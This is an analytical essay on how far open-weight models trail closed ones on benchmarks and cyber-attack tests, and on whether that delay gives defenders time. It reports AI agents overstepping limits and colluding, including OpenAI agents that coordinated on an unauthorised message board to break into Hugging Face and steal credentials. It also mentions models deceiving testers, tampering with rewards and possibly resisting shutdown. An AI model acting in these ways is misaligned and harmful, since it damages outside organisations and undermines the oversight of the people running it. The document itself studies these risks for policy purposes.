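Another way to measure a lag is to time how long open models take to reach a given score. For each of a series of thresholds on a benchmark, say every 5 percentage points, the lag is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Raschka, using a different index, gets the same interval for R1, 130 days.

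Across about 110 such crossings on 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If the private tests measure the gap accurately, public benchmarks understate it by almost half. This is probably because some developers of open models train on public questions or very similar material, which raises their models' scores faster than their general ability. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

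This evidence has weaknesses. Few benchmarks test every important model, so it takes judgment to decide whether the first open model recorded crossing a threshold was really the first. Some "private" tests have partly leaked to closed labs, which would inflate closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag. But public and private tests share no questions, and their results differ widely. Epoch's analysts accept the same point about their own index and give it as one reason their estimate may be too low.

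When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the leading closed model and the leading open one widened from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of the index. The increase can't all be attributed to secrecy, since the company also replaced several tests. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, notes that the new version gives much more weight to practical work by agents.

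The gap also varies widely from test to test. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro got 37 per cent on a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 68 per cent. But Kimi came first among all models, open or closed, on a test of command-line work.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits a particular era, so one fixed set should not be used to measure all past models. Once most models score above 90 per cent on a test, it can hardly distinguish between them, and an open model looks level with the frontier because frontier models have little room to score higher.

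Scores from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, illustrate this. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June with three American closed models. The figures below are percentages.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
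| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 does as well as any model on the science questions, but it scores only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on PortBench. ExploitBench shows that a public test can also reveal a wide gap if it is hard enough.

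To turn such results into a date, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the closed model whose ability is nearest the open model's. GLM-5.2's estimated ability was level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

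### Cyber attacks

Tests of hacking ability deserve more weight here than general indexes, because an untethered agent could hack without a bank account or a signed contract. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test.

Each narrow task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months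 older.

The ranges are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

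AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The upper figure seems better for agents. AISI reasonably treats the network ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but an agent that attacks a network has to string many steps together. The 4-to-7-month estimate also describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lagged by more than that on the network range.

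The open models were also much cheaper at advertised prices:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek-V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A task that both models solved every time | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A task that both models solved every time | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: $0.28 |

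DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails Opus in capability, but an attacker could buy about 70 runs of it for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help a great deal with a step the model manages one time in twenty, but not with a step it can never manage.

CAISI used a different set of hacking tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Barry found a longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber skills, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Barry's tests differ from those of the two government institutes, so the longer lag doesn't prove that the gap has widened.

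### Kimi K3 and the frontier of April 2026

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag did not indicate whether open models would make similar jumps. Kimi K3 provided the first real test of this in July.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks on flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The best American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3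 on none.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has given it a way in and told it to attack. They add that the range has no human defenders or alarms, and that its designers deliberately left a route in.

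The institutes gave no lag in months, and their overall cyber score for K3 rests on ExploitBench alone. A rough lower limit is still possible. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench, well above K3. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April and K3's weights were due by 27 July, so on this test K3 was more than three months behind. (The comparison is loose. GLM-5.2 itself scored 21 per cent in one assessment and 24 in the other, so the set-up matters by a few points.)

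The network range results allow a different reading. GPT-5.5 had completed the range in three runs out of ten in AISI's spring tests, and K3 completed it in one out of ten about three months after GPT-5.5's release. The lag was therefore about three months if a single success by an open model is enough. If the model must succeed reliably, open models were still behind, because the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

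### The newest figures

Raschka's comparison of 3 December 2026 is the most recent. It uses a second index from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which places models from different years on one continuous scale. For each open model, he compares the day its weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release in 2024 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

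| Measurement | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open model each day, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model each day, general index | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
| Threshold crossings, 2026 | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Threshold crossings, 2026 | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Open models from January to September 2025, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
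| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, network ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all tests | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
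| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general index | 6 months |

Raschka's three-month estimate for the leading open-weight model is at the low end, and probably too short for judging untethered agents. It comes from a general index, and K3, the previous model in the same family, did much worse on hard cyber tasks than its general scores would suggest. Nobody in the table has tested K3.1 Pro on a network range.

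@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes the analyst firm RedMonk's view that what matters is whether a model is good enough for practical work. RedMonk estimates that closed models reached that level in November 2025 and open-weight models in April 2026, or July at the latest. The standard is vague, but it implies a lag of five to eight months.

### From months to length of task

The length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time is a more concrete measure of what an agent can do than index points are. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need for the task. If that length doubles every D months, a lag of L months divides it by 2^(L/D).

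If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, an open model that lags by four months can handle tasks half as long as the closed model can. A lag of seven months divides the length by 2^1.75, or about 3.4. The last column below shows the resulting task lengths when the closed model can handle twelve-hour tasks.

| Lag | Task length divided by | Open model's task length |
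|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 8.5 hours |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 6 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.2 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 3.6 hours |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 2.1 hours |

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every seven months, a four-month lag would divide that length by only 1.5 and a seven-month lag by 2. The calculation also assumes that open models trail closed ones by a fixed time, on long tasks as well as short ones. GLM-5.2's results suggest that the lag is greater on long tasks, since it was further behind on the network range than on the narrow tasks. For long attacks, dividing by 3.4 is therefore probably more accurate than dividing by 2.

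A constant lag in months also means a growing gap in the length of tasks the models can complete. If open models trail by four months and task length doubles every four months, the gap is one hour when the closed model can complete two-hour tasks, and eight hours when it can complete sixteen-hour tasks.

### What biases the figures

Several features of the tests make open models look worse than they are. Getting the best out of a model takes work on its instructions, tools and settings, which researchers call elicitation. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Elicitation can make a noticeable difference even on simple tests. When CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai supplies for mathematics questions, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. Hostile users can spend as long as they like tuning a downloaded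 model, so they may get better results from it than the institutes did.

Hosting faults may also exaggerate the lag. Researchers with secret test questions don't want to send them to a Chinese developer's own service, so they often rent the model from another company, whose set-up may lower the scores without anyone noticing. This would mainly affect private tests, where the lag looks longest. CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. It still found a lag of six months and a very wide gap on PortBench, so bad hosting can't be the whole explanation.

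Token limits could distort the comparison in either direction. A limit stops a model that would have got further with more tokens, and the same limit allows very different spending when one model costs a seventieth as much per run. To test whether its limit mattered, AISI raised it from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million on all 96 narrow tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones.

CAISI also tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off to measure their full capability, but ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. An attacker may therefore already get more use from an open model that complies with his requests than from a closed one that blocks them, however far the open model trails in laboratory tests. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the joint evaluation.

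The most important bias, however, makes the lag look shorter than it is. The table measures every lag from the day a closed model reached the public, but labs use their models internally before that. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch's analysts point out that closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models altogether, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model without enough public results can't appear in the index.

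Outsiders can rarely tell how long a model has been in internal use. For example, Epoch lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024, but the version it tested was released on 16 April 2025. That gap of 117 days is nearly as long as the whole four-month lag. The version in the lab may have differed from the one released, and models also change after they first appear. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview could complete a second range that no model had solved before.

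The right starting date depends on who runs the agents. A lab's own agents have a capability from the day the lab first runs them. Customers get it on the release date, and operators who want to avoid every provider get it only when the weights come out. K3 was available from 16 July, but its weights were not due until 27 July, so the lag should include those 11 days for anyone who wants to run an agent on their own hardware.

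### What could lengthen or close the lag

Distillation is one reason open models catch up so quickly. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it can start on the day the stronger model goes on sale.

The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve K3 and of using NVIDIA chips subject to American export controls. If he is right about Fable, distilling it can have contributed only late in K3's training, because by Raschka's dates Fable 5 came out on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot launched K3.

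The Decoder suggests that distillation would also explain why K3 is so much better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. This is plausible but far from certain, because closed models had just made their large jump in hacking ability, and any model trained before then would have looked weak by comparison. GLM-5.2 had the opposite profile, trailing by four months on cyber and six overall.

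If The Decoder's explanation is correct, closed labs could lengthen the lag for particular dangerous skills by refusing requests that involve them. They could lengthen it more generally by catching customers who collect answers in bulk, and identity checks on accounts would help with that. Nobody outside a lab can distil a model that the lab keeps entirely to itself.

The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. According to @IT, RedMonk finds that companies are, overall, waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that commercial reasons are replacing safety reviews as the cause. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, has moved to a closed model called Muse Spark. Alibaba still publishes a small model on free terms but restricts commercial use of its largest one. RedMonk doubts there is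 a clear way to make money from open weights, although the Chinese state supports several of the developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion.

By Raschka's figures, the lag on 3 December was three months with Chinese models included and six months with only American ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag would roughly double at once, then grow by a month every month until somebody else caught up with their last releases. The White House hinted in July at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Such a ban might reduce the developers' income, but it would not affect copies that people already have.

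Americans who want their own country to lead in open models push in the other direction. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting closed labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Regular releases from the strongest labs would shorten the lag between open and closed models, but cooperation against distillation, one purpose of the antitrust protection, would make it harder for everyone else to keep up.

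## What a delay of some months can be used for

The case for tethering can hold even if every capability eventually reaches everyone who wants it. The cyber tests suggest that the newest hacking abilities take four to seven months to spread that widely, and other people can use those months to prepare. AISI gives this as one reason for measuring the gap between closed and open-weight models. Whether this argument works depends on how much people can do in so short a time and whether preparation can reduce the danger.

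### Where the window comes from

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a few large developers reach each new capability first. A model's performance depends on how much computing the developer's money buys and how well the training algorithms use it. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year (the performance effect), which benefits the biggest spenders too.

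Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then the large developers had moved on to much better models. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread the same way, appearing first at the largest developers and later everywhere else. They call the time in between a "critical period".

The paper's basic model assumes that people only have the capabilities they can afford to train. It acknowledges that someone who downloads published weights pays no training cost. For open-weight models, the length of the delay therefore depends mostly on what publishers decide to release and when. The paper also mentions an exception in which there would be no delay at all, because a dangerous biological tool could need so little computing that a small developer whom nobody is watching could build it first. AlphaFold, which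 predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model of the same year.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, turned the idea into a policy proposal. Toner calls the period an "adaptation buffer" and argues that it is a better goal than permanent nonproliferation. A rule about the frontier, meaning the best model at the time, only ever has to cover a few companies, while a rule about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people every year as the capability gets cheaper. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anyone's soil.

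She would use the buffer for defences such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into security software before attackers have anything similar, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" in much the same way, to mean whatever reduces the expected harm from a given level of diffusion.

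Toner counts the buffer from the moment someone can clearly forecast a capability, so the buffer can begin before the capability exists. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun. A good forecast can therefore give defenders more time than the measured lag, and a publisher can extend the buffer further by delaying an open release.

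Scott Alexander applied the argument to AI takeover in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and expects the gap to stay that size. If closed models were aligned, meaning they reliably did what their developers intended, and open ones were dangerous, there would be six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. This depends on closed models being aligned, and Alexander also thinks nobody currently knows how to align AI.

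He is pessimistic, though, about whether people prepare for anything. He thinks the public resents even the smallest burden of preparation and then overreacts after the first small disaster, and he cites September 11, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in. If he's right, most of the delay will be wasted unless some harm occurs during it. The Hugging Face case suggests that harm can occur early enough, because the agents came from a closed lab and the warning therefore came while their abilities were still accessible only through a company.

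### From noticing to defending

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the danger, discloses it, convinces other people and then gets defences in place. The best recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, rather than putting the model on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks of the scheme.

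Anthropic used none of the time after its April announcement to discover the model's dangerous capability. It wrote in May that it had been scanning open-source software with the model for "the last few months", so it had probably started before the announcement. But Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous capability until the model is widely available, when malicious users may find it too.

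Disclosure was also quick. In April, the month of the announcement, AISI reported that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

People took longer to believe in Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities, and not everyone was convinced. The partners could see the flaws in their own code, and within a month they had found more than ten thousand that they or the model rated high or critical. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). But the same month, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He complained that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it.

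His complaint is fair, but it's hard to see how Anthropic could have met it, because a detailed proof that a flaw exists also shows attackers how to exploit it. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's partial solution is to publish a cryptographic hash of each finding, which reveals nothing now but lets anyone check the full report against it later. That can eventually show that Anthropic didn't make up the findings after the fact, but it doesn't persuade a sceptic in June.

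Some people needed more evidence of the risks. On 30 October, almost seven months after the announcement, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October" as the moment the risks began to materialise.

### Patching against the clock

Defenders can work quickly when they are repairing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that business customers of one of its security tools, which runs on a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

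Open-source software is much slower to patch, because volunteers maintain a lot of it and an outsider has to report each flaw to them privately. Anthropic keeps a public count of its own reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
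|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about three a day, and 4,458 remained unpatched in November. At that pace, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if the models found nothing else, and they will find more. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

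The four-year figure is crude. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, some unchecked reports are false alarms, and some flaws are too minor to be worth fixing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company removed many duplicates from the November total, so the totals for the two dates aren't strictly comparable. On the other hand, "patched" means only that the maintainer has a fix, which users still have to install.

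Anthropic gave a more encouraging estimate in May, writing that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably describes flaws that were fixed quickly. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were still recent, and wrote that some maintainers had asked it to send them more slowly.

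The table below turns all this into a rough estimate. The installation times come from the 45-day convention and aren't measurements.

| Step | When it goes well | When it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Before release | After release, possibly by an attacker |
| Disclosing | The same month | Months, if findings wait for human review |
| Believing | 1 month | 2 to 7 months |
| Writing a fix | 2 weeks | 3 months or more |
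| Installing it | 6 weeks | 6 weeks or more |
| **Total** | **About 3 months** | **At least 6 or 7 months** |

A well-run software company can finish patching during a four-month delay, but a volunteer project that learns of flaws late and patches slowly will probably not finish even in seven months. Seven months from early April is early November, almost exactly when the dashboard showed 12 per cent of reported flaws patched.

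It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a window is worthless if the work doesn't fit inside it. Suppose a defence takes D months to build and open models lag by L months. If attackers had the capability from the first day, people would be exposed for D months. With the lag, they are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L. A defence that takes ten months with a lag of six leaves four months of exposure instead of ten. (This assumes that defenders start at once and work equally fast either way, which Alexander would doubt.)

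A bigger worry is that the delays overlap. By 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two newer closed models broke into a much better defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The four-to-seven-month delay before open-weight models match that ability had therefore begun while most of the flaws reported since spring were still unfixed.

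In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high in severity. Mythos Preview had already scanned the browser that spring. An open model that catches up with Mythos will presumably find mostly the sort of flaw that Mythos found, which Mozilla has fixed. Scanning with this year's closed model therefore gives some protection against next year's open one, but much less against next year's closed one, so defenders have to keep scanning with newer models.

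OpenAI sent proposed patches with the 304 critical Linux flaws it disclosed. If maintainers can trust such patches, the slowest step might go much faster.

### What tethers add to the window

Keeping the weights closed doesn't by itself give defenders a head start. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April without strong safeguards to anyone with a payment card, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders, and the lag of open-weight models would hardly have mattered. The partners had a head start because Anthropic knew who they were, decided who else could join and could cut any of them off.

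So the warning argument already relies on tethers, because identity checks keep the newest capability away from anonymous customers during the months before an open model can replace it. This answers much of the objection, at least for attackers who need the newest capability.

During the delay, a developer can also learn from watching how people use the model. OpenAI reported in November that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models. Nobody can count such attempts on downloaded copies. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once.

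Theft could undo this even for a closed model, because a stolen copy has no tether. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might steal the weights.

Restricting access also excludes most defenders. About 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview by June, but many hospitals, water companies and small software firms had not. Each new partner helps to repair more software but also adds another account that someone could hijack. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program tries to reach more defenders without opening access to everyone, by relaxing some safeguards on its ordinary models for security professionals who pass a check. Such a programme seems to need some form of identity tether.

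### When the warning fails

The argument assumes that a lab will disclose what it finds, and it might not. Labs compete, and they are more secretive than they used to be. Glasswing is a favourable case, because news that a model is very good at finding flaws is good advertising. Schneier called the scheme a "fantastic PR move". A lab would gain much less from announcing that its model had resisted shutdown. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require large developers to evaluate the risks of proliferation and share their findings, which would help.

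A lab may also not know when to report a model's behaviour, because there is no agreed threshold for danger. Hacking is easier to judge, since AISI's simulated networks and public tests such as ExploitBench let outsiders compare models, and OpenAI has its own "Critical" rating. Nothing similar exists for loss of control. Researchers have run experiments in which models deceived their testers or tampered with their training reward signal, but other researchers looked at the same results and weren't alarmed, so two honest labs could see the same behaviour and only one might report it.

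One developer that publishes despite the warning is enough to end the delay, because a single strong open-weight model gives everyone much the same abilities as ten would. The delay therefore lasts only until the fastest developer willing to publish catches up, whatever the others do.

Governments probably could not forbid such releases in time. An effective ban would have to include at least the United States, China and the European Union, because users elsewhere could otherwise download the model and companies could move their work abroad. Four to seven months is very little time to negotiate such a ban and start enforcing it. Leaks would also weaken it, and nobody could stop people from sharing copies without intrusive surveillance.

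These last two difficulties are serious for anyone who hopes to stop diffusion. They weaken the reply considered here much less, because it starts from the premise that diffusion will happen. Mozilla, for example, can fix Firefox without a treaty. But some defences do need new law. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may not all screen their orders unless the law requires it, and Pilz and colleagues note that defensive AI systems might need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks. For these defences, the slowness of governments does weaken the reply.

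### New abilities from old weights

The delay can also end without anyone publishing a new model, because later techniques may draw new abilities out of weights that are already public. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which wasn't a reasoning model. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, that September. By February 2025 a public dataset called s1 offered a cheap way to teach an ordinary model to reason at length, by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked examples of reasoning. Anyone with a copy of Llama could then try this.

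The altered Llama made little difference at the time because DeepSeek-R1 was already available, reasoned well and cost much less to run. If R1 had been closed, the altered Llama might have become the strongest open reasoning model, seven months after Meta lost the chance to reconsider releasing Llama's weights.

A safety test on release day can therefore show only what people can get a model to do with the methods available then. The amount of computing used in training, or how well the model predicts text, may be a better guide to what it could do later. But a law based on such measures would be awkward to write.

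The lags measured so far compare models as they were when tested. If the next jump comes mainly from a cheap technique and its discoverer publishes it, open models could catch up in the few days or weeks it takes to fine-tune them. Toner lists this among the ways her strategy could fail. This catch-up must have a limit, since a thousand examples can't give a weak model all the knowledge of a strong one, but nobody can predict where it is. A lab that finds such a technique might prolong the delay more by keeping the technique secret than by keeping its weights closed.

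### Which dangers preparation can absorb

A delay of some months is most useful for fixing software flaws. Once someone has written a fix, every machine can install it, and repeated attacks on that flaw will then fail. The damage before then could still be large. Alexander expects it to reach billions of dollars and lead to panic and a ban on open weights, but he doesn't think the internet would collapse. Even late patches are worth having, because each one reduces the harm.

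Biological weapons are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The remaining defences are mostly physical and slow to put in place. In six months, a government could stockpile masks and perhaps get more DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which would help regardless of which model the attacker used, but it couldn't develop the universal flu vaccine on Toner's list. By the formula above, if D is five years, a six-month lag removes only a tenth of the exposure.

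Alexander is more hopeful about biology. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack that kills two people would prompt a crackdown before anyone could kill a city. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempts between those two stages. But he thinks attempts will become more common as they get easier, and that hacking will have alarmed people by then. The second point seems stronger, given how much attention the Hugging Face break-in drew, but a scare about hacking won't necessarily lead to rules that address pathogens.

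Preparation helps least against loss of control. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because people have long experience with dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Alexander expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its intentions until it is ready to strike, so there might be no small disaster to learn from, and he thinks the necessary alignment research could take years. His six months of warning would help only if a closed system showed the danger first and its developer recognised it. Even then, much of the useful response would be to stop the open release, which is again difficult if a publisher is willing to go ahead and a treaty is slow to negotiate. If nobody can build a defence, D has no limit, and the lag delays the danger by L months but doesn't reduce it.

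## Whether misbehaving agents from closed labs stay tethered

A second reply to the objection concerns loss of control, where advance warning helps least. An agent that stops doing what its developer wants doesn't gain its own weights or computers. It still works by sending requests to a closed model on chips that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can refuse the next request. The public availability of Kimi K3 doesn't affect whether OpenAI can switch off an OpenAI agent.

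To get free, the agent would need a copy of its own weights and the hardware to run them, or a different model that could continue its task. Several incidents in 2026 show how far this dependence holds in practice, though they are an imperfect test because the agents don't seem to have been trying to get free. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all say their agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them.

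The table counts from the first known act against an outside organisation.

| Incident | Tether | Who noticed | Who could stop the agent | First act to notice | Notice to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face, July | OpenAI ran the models in its own research environment | Hugging Face saw an intruder; an alert at OpenAI led to the agents | OpenAI | 8 days | 5½ hours to start stopping runs; 10 days to shut down the last version of the model |
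| Claude models in three organisations, from April | Anthropic ran the tests with a contractor | Anthropic, reading old transcripts | Anthropic, probably also the contractor | About 3 months for the earliest | Same day, for all cyber tests |
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI ran the model internally | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | Presumably nothing left to stop; 29 days to tell the government |
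| Agents in AISI's cyber test, July | AISI ran the agents on its own research systems | AISI's security team | AISI | Up to 3 days | Within 1 hour |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was running the test without its usual safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research employee to OpenAI to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 that joined the attack.

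The agents gained a good deal of control over other people's computers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and stored files in someone's account on another service.

But the reply is well supported on this point, because the models never moved to any of those places. The outside machines carried out commands from models that OpenAI was running. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though it doesn't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack only on 20 July, so it can't have ended the runs for that reason. The agents had stolen credentials and footholds in several companies, but an agent whose run was over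 couldn't use them. OpenAI's timeline of key events doesn't mention any agent copying model weights.

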